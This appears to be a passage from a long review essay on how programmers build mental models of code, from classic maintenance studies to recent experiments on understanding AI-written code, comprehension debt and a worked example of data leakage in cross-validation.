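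Lehmen and colleagues reasonably reply that Centaur relied less than Llama on people's earlier answers and, across all the data, benefited more from the code and the task description. This suggests that Centaur learned something from psychology experiments that carries over to code. But they compared it only with Llama, left out tasks with long written answers and didn't try to predict how long people took. The two studies in which Centaur failed to beat Llama both concerned small code patterns that people tend to misread, though it beat Llama in a third study of such patterns.

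None of this shows which of the two models a reader has built. Apart from ratings, the most common task was to say what a piece of code outputs, which a reader can often do by running it in her head. Even if Centaur predicted that Ines would wrongly say yes to the fourth question, the prediction wouldn't show whether she had misunderstood the report or guessed.

### A minimal test

A small experiment could check whether questions about control flow and function measure different things. It would need 12 short programs, each in three versions. The first is the original. The second replaces all meaningful names with letters and omits the printed labels. The third keeps the names and labels but has its lines in random order, without indentation.

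Readers would study each program in silence and then, without seeing the code, answer one question about control flow and one about function. They would write short answers, which are much harder to guess than yes or no. For the order-average program, the control-flow question could be what happens right after the program reads the end marker. The function question could be what the office learns from the printed figure and which clients are left out of it. Readers would get no questions about data flow, since researchers disagree about which model it belongs to. The scorers would not know which version each reader had studied.

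Each reader would see four programs in each version and no program twice. Different groups would see different combinations, so that every program appeared equally often in all three versions. The order of the tasks should also vary. Wyrich and colleagues found that 24 of the 69 experiments in which everyone received every treatment didn't report this or a similar precaution. Researchers would compare each question only with itself across versions, so it wouldn't matter if function questions were harder in general.

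If the questions measure two models, the results should look like this:

| Version | Control-flow answers | Function answers |
|---|---|---|
| Letters instead of names | About as good as for the original | Worse |
| Lines in random order | Worse | About as good as for the original |

If both kinds of answer got worse by similar amounts in both versions, the questions would probably be measuring one general ability to understand code. If the version with letters worsened only the function answers but the version in random order worsened both, the result would be ambiguous, because the situation model might depend on the program model, or the shuffled code might just be unpleasant to read.

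Teasley's experiment with nonsense names already supports the first row of the table for novices. The second row is less certain. Even if the results matched both rows, four answers of each kind per version would be enough only to compare groups. To find out whether Ines in particular has a situation model, an experimenter would have to ask her about many more programs.

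## Whether findings from short programs hold for large systems

Most of the readers in these experiments could have read the whole program. Pennington used 15-line segments and a longer program of 200 lines, Fix and colleagues used 135 lines, and Burkhardt and colleagues used about 550. A production system can have millions of lines. Pennington's programmers had four and a half minutes for each segment, or 18 seconds per line, and still got a third of the questions about function wrong. At that pace, reading a million lines would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and other programmers would have changed much of the code by then.

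### Reading a part and choosing which part

One argument for applying the short-program findings to large systems is that people read large systems a piece at a time. Pennington adapted her segments from full-length programs in use at companies. Someone who opens one routine in a million-line system still has to work out its control flow and its purpose. If control flow is the easier of the two in an experiment, it may also be easier in a large system.

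The objection is that Pennington did much of a maintainer's work by choosing the 15 lines. Programmers fixing a fault in a large system have to decide which code might matter and leave the rest unread. By the time they open a routine, they usually have some idea of its purpose, which Pennington's readers didn't have when they saw a segment. Their choices also limit what they learn, since they can only guess how the code they skipped runs.

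### What readers miss when they skip code

The best-known warning against skipping code comes from *Mental models and software maintenance* (Littman, Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues, 1987). Experienced programmers were filmed as they enhanced a small personnel database program. Some read systematically, tracing data between routines, while others read as needed, studying only what seemed necessary. The paper reports that the systematic readers' changes worked and the as-needed readers' changes failed.

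Only the systematic readers had learned how the parts interacted, which Littman and colleagues called causal knowledge. As Wyrich explains, they called a mental model strong if it included causal knowledge, and weak if it contained only static knowledge of what each part does.

Suppose the order-average program is one of several that read the same monthly file. Another lists the clients who ordered nothing, so that the sales office can phone them. A programmer who has to make the file smaller finds the routine that writes it and changes the routine to skip every client with a quantity of zero. He checks the order-average program, which still prints 10.0, but the phone list is now empty. He may have known that the office phones inactive clients, but he lacked the causal knowledge that the list depends on the zeros in the file.

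A weak model therefore looks like a situation model with much of the program model missing. The match isn't exact, because the systematic readers got their causal knowledge by following data flow, which many researchers consider part of the situation model.

### Professionals with a 636-line program

The database program had only 200 lines, so a careful reader could trace all of it. In a 1991 experiment reported in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, Koenemann and Robertson used a program three times as long, an uncommented Pascal text formatter with a main program and 39 routines. Twelve experienced programmers each made one of four changes to it, such as centering the headers and footers. They asked for one listing, description or chart at a time and explained each request aloud.

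The programmers in Koenemann and Robertson's study opened, on average, a fifth of the routines, which contained less than a third of the code. Nobody studied more than about half of the code. They never saw even a mention of 24% of the routines. They read closely only the code they had to change or wanted to copy, along with some code that seemed to interact with it, and they used charts and the main program mostly to find their way around. Across all four tasks, the researchers found only two cases of someone intensively running code in their head.

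Programmers inferred much of what the code did from names. One correctly guessed that there must be a routine called `puthead`, but admitted not knowing or caring where the program called it from. This programmer had an idea of what the routine did before learning anything about its control flow.

The programmers generally did well, although they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson think most of these would have become obvious if the programmers could have tested their changes. That depends on what they would have tested, since running the order-average program again wouldn't have revealed the empty phone list.

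Koenemann and Robertson attribute the difference between their results and Littman's to the size of the program. Size may be part of the explanation, but their 636-line program is still tiny, and their procedure also encouraged selective reading. The programmers knew what they had to change before they saw any code, they had been advised to work efficiently, and they had to request every listing. They said afterwards that they had worked in their normal way, but they also reported that switching between pieces of information took a lot of effort. They had also all read a summary of the program, so they started with a rough situation model.

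### Whether the gaps fill in

A programmer who reads a small part of the code for one task may read a different part for the next. In *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck recorded which files 30 professionals, apparently the same experts whose mental models Corritore compared, opened in an airline database of about 800 lines. They opened 75% of the files during half an hour of study. When they modified the program a week or so later, they opened 46% for one change and 39% for the next. By the end they had opened almost every routine, and Corritore and Wiedenbeck concluded that programmers build up broad knowledge of a program over successive tasks.

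Much of that breadth came from the half hour set aside for study, which a maintainer with an urgent fault may not get. Corritore and Wiedenbeck point out that a programmer can open a file without reading it.

Understanding seems less certain to accumulate over a longer period. In *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, Singer and Lethbridge followed one engineer for two years after he joined a large telecommunications company. They met him every one to six weeks, watched him work and usually asked him to draw a map of the system as he understood it. When he fixed faults, he learned only what the problem required and tended to forget it once he moved on. When he added a feature, he tried to understand how all the system's features worked together and consulted documents and colleagues as well as the code.

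Singer and Lethbridge conclude that the choice of strategy depends on the goal and not on the type of programmer, because the same person used both. One engineer is weak evidence for that, though the study lasted two years, far longer than any of the experiments. Even his broader strategy focused on features and the interfaces between them, which is far less thorough than tracing every path.

An overview can still help when a program is too long to trace completely. In *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas asked 38 computer science students to remove every use of ISBN numbers from a 3,600-line library system in Java and to add borrowers' e-mail addresses. The researchers called students systematic if they tried to get an overview before making changes, by reading the documentation or the code or by running the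 program.

| Strategy | First change correct | Second change correct | Both correct | Median time for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic (22 students) | 82% | 86% | 73% | 112 minutes |
| As-needed (16 students) | 62% | 75% | 50% | 107 minutes |

The systematic students were slower on the first change and faster on the second, so the overview added little to their total time. But the difference between 16 of 22 and 8 of 16 could easily arise by chance, and the students chose their own strategies, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to start with an overview. "Systematic" also has a much looser meaning here than in Littman's study. A student who ran the program and looked through the class diagrams would count as systematic without tracing any data between routines.

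### Developers at their own desks

For *How Do Professional Developers Comprehend Software?* (2012), Roehm, Tiarks and colleagues watched 28 professionals at seven companies in Germany and Spain work for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers chose themselves, then interviewed them for another 45. According to the paper's list of participants, 26 of the 28 already knew the program they were working on, whereas in most of the laboratory studies all the participants were new to the code.

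The developers tried to avoid comprehension where they could. Fourteen copied and adapted existing code, which meant they didn't have to understand it fully. Ten used their experience to find a starting point and filter out irrelevant code. Seventeen used the program's user interface, as a customer might, to test what they expected the program to do. A person can learn a lot this way about what a program accomplishes without reading its code. Participants in the short experiments couldn't do this because they were given only a listing.

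Sixteen developers ran the program in a debugger to see what happened inside it. They were presumably learning about its control flow and state, but the computer did the tracing. Pennington's readers had to trace the program in their heads, so her error rates may be weak evidence of what a developer can find out at work.

Roehm and colleagues didn't record whether developers read code systematically or as needed, and they didn't test anyone's understanding. Their results show how developers look for information, but not how much of a program model or situation model they build.

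### Levels of a system

In *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson argue that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding code. They interviewed 11 experienced developers, managers, architects and entrepreneurs for about an hour each and later surveyed other developers. They describe a system as a hierarchy of routines, classes, packages and subsystems. An expert may follow every path through one routine, but nobody can do that for a large system. Instead, people understand some components as black boxes, knowing what they do, and others as white boxes, knowing how they work inside.

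Levy and Feitelson also describe a system by its flows, the ways control passes from one part to another. Flows exist at every level. In the order-average program, control returns from line 10 to line 5. One level up, a sales database might write the monthly file and then start the program that reads it. Someone can know the second flow without knowing how the loop works.

A model's level of detail doesn't determine whether it is a program model or a situation model. A maintainer can have a program model of the whole system as long as it is coarse enough. Black-box knowledge of a component isn't always a situation model either, because the component's job may be purely technical, such as compressing files.

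The claim that the two activities differ in kind is harder to accept. Von Mayrhauser and Vans, whose engineers mostly worked on systems of at least 40,000 lines, assumed a continuum from short pieces of code to full systems. Levy and Feitelson themselves say that a person can often zoom in from a flow between subsystems to the flow within a class, which suggests a continuum. They also say that understanding a system is largely detached from code, but that in practice developers concentrate almost entirely on code because design documents are missing or out of date. These statements can both be true if people read code to discover the system's structure. Still, in interviews, experts can only describe their understanding, and the engineer Vans interviewed about his methods tended to give textbook answers.

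### What becomes of the two models

A maintainer of a large system will most likely have a broad situation model and a patchy program model. She knows roughly what most parts of the system are for, but she knows how the code runs only where a recent task required it. Elsewhere she has at most a coarse idea of the flows. A case that Levy and Feitelson cite gives a sense of the proportions. An engineer named Kulkarni, who needed to understand a system of 500,000 lines in order to reuse it, eventually identified about 25,000 lines (5%) that were critical to understanding the rest.

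If this is right, the order in which Pennington's readers developed their models may be uncommon in maintenance. Although her 200-line program had comments about its purpose, readers did better on control flow until they had a change to make. Maintainers almost always have a change to make, and they often learn what a component is for from its name, its users or a colleague long before they open it.

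However, Koenemann and Robertson's programmers also had gaps in their situation models. They didn't know that a quarter of the routines existed, and some of the routines that nobody opened were complex and specific to text formatting. Ten of Roehm's developers indicated that the rationale behind code and its intended use were important but hard to find. In a company where each team looks after one component, a maintainer might have both a program model and a situation model of that component but neither for the rest of the system. The patches in the program model could also matter more than their size suggests, because faults like the empty phone list come from connections between parts that seem unrelated.

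The bigger weakness is that none of these researchers measured the two models separately in a large system. They counted files, watched people work or asked them about their work, and the broad situation model is inferred from what people could do without reading much code.

### Testing people on a system they maintain

Heinonen and colleagues found that research on programmers' mental models has declined, and they call for studies of people working with modern practices and tools. Researchers could start with a team that maintains one large system, using the version history to see which routines each person has changed and when. They could pick routines that some members changed last month, others changed over a year ago and others have never touched. Everyone would then answer the same questions from memory, such as what a routine is for, what it does after a failed lookup, and which other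 components depend on its output. Differences in difficulty between routines matter less if each routine is recent work for one person and unknown to another.

If maintainers have a broad situation model and a patchy program model, then for routines they have never touched, their answers about function should be only slightly worse and their answers about control flow much worse. If both kinds of answer were equally bad for those routines, the situation model would be patchy too. Answers about dependencies would show whether maintainers know the coarse flows between components even where they don't know the code.

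Testing maintainers on routines they changed over a year ago would help show whether their knowledge accumulates or is forgotten. If Corritore and Wiedenbeck are right, maintainers should still know a good deal about how these routines run, but if the telecommunications engineer is typical, they should do hardly better on control flow than colleagues who never opened the files. Researchers would have to leave names out of the questions about function wherever possible, because a maintainer could otherwise answer from the names, the way Koenemann and Robertson's programmer found `puthead`.

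## What people understand of code an AI wrote

A maintainer can often ask the person who wrote an unfamiliar routine to explain it, but if an AI wrote it, there may be nobody who ever understood it. AI-written code is no longer unusual. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its coding tool, Claude Code, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026.

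Programmers who write a program by hand build both models along the way. To write the order-average program, a programmer has to decide which clients the average covers and write a loop that stops at the end marker. If she forgets line 10, the program hangs and she has to find out why. If she instead asks an AI for "the average order among clients who ordered this month", she already has a situation model because she has thought about the report, but she can get a program model only by reading the code. A colleague who reviews the code has to reconstruct both models.

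Someone reading code an AI wrote may also be unable to find out why it was written that way. A human author could explain that line 12, whose result the program never prints, served an earlier version of the report. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied developers who use coding agents, AI systems that edit a codebase themselves instead of only suggesting code. The researchers point out that a developer may see what an agent changed but not why a dependency moved or an old behavior disappeared.

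If this is right, using an AI should weaken the program model more than the situation model, at least for the person who wrote the prompt. Experiments so far test this only indirectly, because most compare total scores or mainly measure one of the two models.

### Faults in self-written, generated and unseen code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compares how well people understand code they wrote, code they prompted for and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The three tasks each required a single Java method: one to remove the last line break from a text, one to convert a percentage into a grade, and one to calculate an invoice from the customer type and order size.

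Each participant wrote one method by hand, produced another with the help of an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The two methods they produced had to pass the researchers' tests. Participants believed the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no special reason to memorize anything.

The experimenter then put four mutations into each of the participant's two methods and five into a prepared solution to the third task. Participants could see the task description while they looked for the mutations, but couldn't run the code.

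| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per mutation found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The third row comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. In that model, people needed about 22% less time per mutation in self-written code than in generated code, but the confidence interval runs from 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be negligible. The difference in accuracy was one extra missed fault for every three people.

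The gap between generated and unseen code is much larger and more certain. People evidently understand a good deal about code after prompting for it, judging it and getting it to pass the tests. Some of that may be familiarity with the problem, since nobody had tried to solve the task behind the unseen code.

The unseen condition is probably the most relevant to code review. An AI wrote the prepared solutions to two of the three tasks, so most participants were in effect reviewing AI code that someone else had requested. They missed a third of the faults in a single method, and about one in eight of their markings was wrong.

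Participants also worked faster with the AI chat, taking 14 and a half minutes on average to produce a method, compared with almost 25 minutes without it. They later spent an extra 30 seconds looking for faults, so the chat was still worth using if the additional fault they missed does no harm. But a single method is about the easiest thing a programmer could have to understand again, so the result provides little evidence about a system in which hundreds of such methods interact.

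The AI was also weak by 2026 standards. Oertel and colleagues ran a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, on their own hardware and switched off its step-by-step reasoning. In ten trials, it never solved the grade task on the first attempt when given only the description. Participants therefore often had to find out what was wrong, which may have taught them how the code ran. A better model would give people less reason to examine the code. Oertel and colleagues suggest that it might also produce code closer to what people expect, which would make the code easier to understand.

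### What the mutations test

The mutations changed a number by one, replaced one named value with another, or altered a condition, the arithmetic or the control flow. In the order-average program, such faults might be `+= 2` instead of `+= 1` in line 6, `!=` instead of `==` in line 8, and a plus instead of the minus in line 11. A reader can find all three by following the code and comparing it with the description.

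This mainly tests the program model. Swapping named values, such as one type of customer for another in the invoice task, is a partial exception, because the code still runs sensibly and readers need the billing rules to see that it is wrong. But the description gave participants those rules, so they didn't have to work out what the code was for. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who prompt for code keep a better situation model than program model.

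Some participants may not have needed either model. Someone who remembers typing `>=` will notice a `>` without thinking about what the line does. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the mutations they found in self-written code, compared with 34% in generated code. Given the totals, that is roughly 74 remembered finds in self-written code and 38 in generated code. Finds that people had to think about were more common in generated code, with about 74 compared with 50 in self-written code. People who remember a line have no need to reason about it, so this doesn't mean they understood the generated code better. But memory for wording could account for the whole advantage of self-written code.

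Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have partly measured recall. They reply that people who rated their own understanding higher also found mutations faster, by about 20% for each point on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence that they measured understanding, since people may rate their understanding by how well they remember the code.

### What other experiments asked

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked separately about the purpose and behavior of code. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered 12 questions about their code without seeing it.

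Agent users did much worse overall, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The difference appeared in three of the four kinds of question.

| Question | What it reaches | Agent users worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these elements or functions are in your code? | Memory for the code's parts | Yes |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in your code? | Memory for wording | Yes |
| What is this snippet for? | Function of one part | Yes |
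| How would the website change if this snippet changed? | Program model | No clear difference |

Agent users did about as well as other participants only on the questions that best tested the program model, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if prompting mainly harmed that model. But these questions showed people the snippet, so they could work out the answer on the spot, as they could have done at work. Each person also got only three such questions. The questions about purpose concerned pieces of the code, such as the function that draws the board, so they don't show that agent users misunderstood the game, whose rules they had all read.

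The students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started from more accurate websites. Among students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the agent gave people better starting code but left them less able to extend it.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) found no reliable loss of comprehension. Fifteen graduate students added two features to a sports web application of about 3,800 lines, the first without AI help and the second with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. With Copilot they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without, and finished the first subtask in half the time. They scored 48% on the comprehension questions with Copilot and 52% without.

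Only 2 of the 15 points were for explaining the purpose of a group of functions. The other 13 were for finding the right file or function, predicting what would happen if a piece of code were removed, and explaining how three functions worked together. The total score therefore reflects the program model and knowledge of where things are far more than the situation model.

Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they started using Copilot. Qiao and colleagues argue that this familiarity should have raised the later scores, which makes the lack of improvement more notable. But fatigue could have lowered those scores, because the second quiz came near the end of a session of almost two hours. The study also had so few participants, whose scores typically varied by about three points out of 15, that it could easily have missed a real difference of one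 point.

One participant comes close to having only a situation model. This participant passed nine tests with Copilot but scored zero out of four on predicting what would happen without certain code, and described using "my knowledge of the larger picture" while the AI handled the smaller tasks. Across the group, participants whose test results improved most with Copilot tended to score lower on these prediction questions than they did without it. The correlation was no longer significant after Qiao and colleagues corrected for having examined five categories, so it does little more than justify a larger study.

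Oertel and colleagues describe two more experiments. In one, Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let the AI write the code. A quiz on a library tests general knowledge that helps people read many programs. It doesn't directly measure either the program model or the situation model of a particular program, though someone who doesn't know what a library's functions do will have trouble building a program model of any code that calls them.

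Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 developers and found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. Developers who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it. Without it, they struggled with comprehension and with applying what they had learned to new tasks. Because the comparison treated comprehension as a whole, it can't show whether they lacked a program model or a situation model.

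### How people used the AI

Averages may hide large differences between users. In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues calculated how many lines of each person's final method came from the AI and how much of the task description the person had copied into prompts. People who scored high on either measure took longer to find each mutation, and those who scored high on both took even longer than the two separate effects would suggest.

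Qiao and colleagues divided their participants into a better and a worse half by comprehension. While using Copilot, the better half returned an average of 10.8 times to inspect code after writing it, compared with 2.3 times for the worse half. The worse half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, and the better half spent 8%.

Among Balepur's agent users, the seven who at some point accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly. The six who at some point typed another prompt instead, which accepted the changes automatically, answered 62% correctly. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot group's average, so looking over each edit may not fully replace writing the code.

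None of these researchers assigned people to a way of working. The file-by-file reviewers already knew more about web development, and in Qiao's study people who understood the application may have inspected the code more because they knew what to look for. Engagement probably helps, but the comparisons would look much the same if able programmers just tended to work more carefully.

Saving time didn't lead people to check more. In Oertel's recordings, 27 people ran the tests on the generated method and 25 ran them on the one they wrote themselves. Ten said in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One recalled thinking, once the tests passed, that any remaining problem was "for my future self".

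### Tools that explain code or show its structure

An AI can also help people read code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave 20 students six Java snippets of about 30 to 70 lines. The researchers wrote the snippets, so the experiment concerns AI explanations, not AI-written code. For half of the snippets, students could ask the AI chatbot Gemini anything they liked. They then answered four questions without it, one each on changing the code, summarizing it, running it mentally and describing its structure. The questions cover both how the code runs and what it does, but the researchers added the scores together. They also chose snippets without specialized domain terms.

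Scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without. About half of all attempts received full marks, so the quiz was too easy to show much of a benefit or a loss.

White and colleagues also measured mental effort. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People react more slowly when their main task demands more of them. Reactions were 11.2% slower in the AI condition, though students didn't rate the work as any harder or easier. During the quiz, when Gemini was no longer available, reactions were still 6.9% slower. White and colleagues suspect that students who had used the AI built weaker mental models and so had to work harder to answer. This is possible, but their answers were just as good, and handling a second screen may have tired them.

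About a quarter of the students described relying on the AI's explanations instead of reading the code. One read the output "almost exclusively" and looked at the code only when they had a small question. Such a reader could learn the purpose of the order-average program from a correct summary without noticing that line 13 divides by the wrong count.

Other tools show how a project is structured. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), by Chou and colleagues, describes an interface that puts a graph of a project's modules and features next to the chat with an agent, with links to the files behind them. Oertel and colleagues report that in a study with 16 people, this shifted developers' understanding toward the relationships between components. This coarse view helps developers see what a change might affect, but it doesn't show how any one loop runs. An AI model also infers the graph from the code, so readers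 could adopt the model's mistakes.

Rasoi, a tool by Sahni and colleagues, compares maps of a codebase before and after an agent's edit and highlights what the agent added, modified or removed. Twelve people used it for a week on their own projects. One had asked an agent to make an Android service "more robust" and saw from a deletion mark that the agent had also removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to split a program into modules, saw no new modules on the map, and then found that the change had broken the code. Both users checked the program against what they wanted it to do, much as Pennington's best readers did when they cross-referenced.

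Ten of the 12 participants agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding, and only two agreed that it made them trust the agent more. Sahni and colleagues consider this a good combination. But they didn't test what anyone understood, and the effort measurements in White's study are a reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own work.

### Comprehension debt

Many developers describe the consequences of using code they don't understand as a debt. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners who build coding agents and similar tools, and surveyed 80 more. In their account, comprehension debt accumulates when agents add code to a system faster than developers can understand and review it. Oertel and colleagues define comprehension debt as a person's having too little understanding of a system to do a particular task. According to Oertel and colleagues, Storey's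 *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding. Some other authors use the same term for a decline in people's ability to think for themselves.

Defining the debt by the task fits the two models well. A programmer who knows only what the order-average report shows is in debt only once she has to repair the loop. By this definition, human-written code also creates debt whenever its author leaves or forgets it, as the telecommunications engineer did with code he had fixed and moved on from.

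The evidence that such debt is growing consists mainly of opinions from practitioners, who disagree. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used AI models to sort a sample of blog articles and Reddit threads about code review. Some writers think reviewers can no longer keep up, others that human review has become unnecessary, and others that developers are losing the understanding review used to give them. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory from these claims, in which the effect of AI depends on a team's expertise and how the team organizes review. They present the theory as something to test, and treat the documents as arguments, not as a record of what happens.

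Practitioners also report benefits. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 21% of survey respondents named code comprehension as something they gained from AI. Nineteen of 20 interviewees said they develop their own understanding before handing unfamiliar work to an AI, and 15 of them do so by asking the AI for explanations. But one interviewee had built a project with unfamiliar technology and could check only how it behaved, not its code.

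Review records are firmer evidence than opinions, though they show only that someone looked at the code. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen toward 14%, about the same as for human-written requests. However, in 40% of the agents' requests, only the developer who had asked for the code examined it. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%.

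Some of Agarwal's results change direction depending on whether a review by the developer who asked for the change counts as independent. Asking for the change also affects comprehension, because the developer already knows its purpose. In Oertel's experiment, people who had prompted for code found more of its faults than people who saw it for the first time. But a developer who misunderstood what the sales office wanted will bring the same misunderstanding to the review.

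Lyu and colleagues describe a proposal to avoid the debt, which they call regenerative software. A team would keep the specifications, tests and infrastructure needed to rebuild the software on demand, and worry less about understanding any particular version of the code. In effect, the team would write down the situation model and do without most of the program model. This can work only if the team has written down everything that people rely on. In the earlier sales office example, nobody had recorded that the phone list depended on the zeros in the monthly file, so a rebuilt program could pass every test and still leave the list empty.

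## Which model reviewers of AI-written machine-learning code build

Machine-learning code typically trains a statistical model on examples and then measures how well the model predicts. Faults in this code can stay hidden for a long time, because the code can run without errors and still print a believable but wrong number. A reviewer has to judge whether that number measures what it is labeled as measuring.

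### An experiment written as a program

In machine-learning code, the program model covers tensors (arrays of numbers), the loops that process them and the calls to libraries. Someone with this model knows how many rows and columns a tensor has at each step. The situation model covers the experiment: what the code estimates, which data it uses, and what the reported number means.

The two come apart in an example from Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of course notes. Researchers want to predict whether a person has cancer from the activity of 1,000 genes, measured in 200 people. They pick the 20 genes most strongly related to the diagnosis and estimate how often a model based on those genes would be wrong. Leaving out the helper functions, the program might look like this in Python:

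```python
# expression: 200 people x 1,000 genes; cancer: 0 or 1 per person
best = top_genes(expression, cancer, 20)                    # 1
errors = []                                                 # 2
for train, test in ten_folds(200):                          # 3
    model = fit(expression[train][:, best], cancer[train])  # 4
    guesses = model.predict(expression[test][:, best])      # 5
    errors.append((guesses != cancer[test]).mean())         # 6
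print("Error on new patients:", sum(errors) / 10)           # 7
```

Line 3 divides the people into ten groups of 20, called folds. On each pass, `test` lists the people in one fold and `train` lists the other 180. The program fits a model to the 180, predicts the diagnoses of the remaining 20 and records the share it got wrong. This is tenfold cross-validation, which is meant to test a model only on people it wasn't trained on.

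The data in the notes are simulated. The gene values are random numbers and a coin flip decides each diagnosis, so any model will misdiagnose about half of all new patients. Yet the notes report an estimated error of 3%.

The fault is in line 1, which uses all 200 diagnoses. Among 1,000 random genes, about 20 will differ between the two groups by more than 2.33 standard errors by chance, and line 1 picks those. With about 100 people in each group, a standard error is √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14 standard deviations, so each chosen gene separates the groups by at least a third of a standard deviation. The squared differences average 0.144, so 20 genes put the groups about √(20 × 0.144) = 1.7 standard deviations apart. A model that puts the boundary halfway between them is wrong about 20% of the time. These differences arose by chance in this sample, which includes the people in every test fold,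 so they help the model there too.

By this calculation, an error of 3% is too low for 200 people and 1,000 genes. It would be less surprising with 50 people, 5,000 genes and the best 100 chosen, because the groups would then be more than seven standard deviations apart. Either estimate is badly wrong when the true error is 50%.

A programmer can fix the program by moving the selection into the loop and using only the training data, as in `top_genes(expression[train], cancer[train], 20)`. With this change, the estimate in the notes is close to 50%.

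### Why neither model is enough

Suppose Ines, who could follow the loop of the order-average program but didn't know what its records stood for, reviews the faulty version. She can confirm that the loop runs ten times, that `fit` receives 180 rows and 20 columns, and that nobody is in both `train` and `test`. The last point may even reassure her.

If she traces the data flow, she can also see that the diagnoses of the people in `test` influence `best`. This is a fault because the program is supposed to estimate the error on new patients, whose diagnoses nobody knows when choosing the genes. Using everyone's diagnosis would be reasonable if the aim were to describe these 200 people.

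Paul, who knew what the sales report was for but ignored its loop, might do no better. He knows that the researchers select 20 genes and use tenfold cross-validation to estimate the error on new patients, but that description fits both the faulty program and the corrected one. To find the fault, he has to realize that information about the test patients must not affect the model, and then look for a line that breaks this rule. A reader therefore needs the situation model, but will find the fault only by checking it against the code, as Pennington's best readers did.

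Paul could also find the problem by shuffling the diagnoses among the patients and running the whole program again. A sound version would then report an error of about 50%, but this one would still report about 20%. He is unlikely to think of this test unless he sees the program as an experiment.

Reviewers can find other faults in such code with only a program model. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that uses an AI model to look for 66 kinds of mistake in scientific Python code, most of which don't make a program crash. In one published speech program, the tool found that the code never used a setting meant to make the random division of the data repeatable. Ines could have found this by following the setting through the code.

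### How common leakage is

Researchers use the term leakage when information about the test data influences training, as in the cancer example. Most surveys of leakage predate coding agents. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) lists reviews of published research in many fields. A 2012 review in medicine found leakage or related errors in 27 of 71 papers, a 2018 review in software engineering in 11 of 58, and a 2020 review in neuropsychiatry in 53 of 100. Samsonau cites a later total of 329 affected papers in 17 fields, and a 2025 analysis that found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of brain-imaging studies.

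These figures don't give a general rate of leakage. Every review in the 2022 table found at least one affected paper, so the table may leave out fields where researchers looked for it and found none. The figures also mostly describe code that people wrote, and there is no comparable figure for AI-written experiments.

Of 32 papers with suitable code, 24 had at least one problem that Samsonau's own tool flagged and a second AI model confirmed. But the second model confirmed only five of the tool's 21 most serious warnings, the category that includes leakage. Many of the other confirmed problems were less serious, such as calculations that don't give exactly the same result twice.

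Expert reviewers can miss leakage too. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) examines a published system for recognizing rescue gestures from a drone. The system's nearly perfect accuracy is consistent with the same people having appeared in both the training and test data. If they did, the system may have learned to recognize those people's movements. Several AI models independently identified this possible leakage. This is only one case, but it shows why a high score can be a reason to look more closely at an experiment.

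### What the review records show

A search found no experiments that tested what reviewers of AI-written machine-learning code understand. The experiments that measured comprehension of AI-written code used ordinary programs, such as invoice programs and games. The evidence on machine-learning code consists of review records, companies' statements and judgments of finished research.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analyzed leading open-source AI projects. As these projects produced more code, people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer per line on code from automated accounts. This evidence is the most relevant because the projects are about AI. But comments per line would also fall if AI-written code were longer, and a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it.

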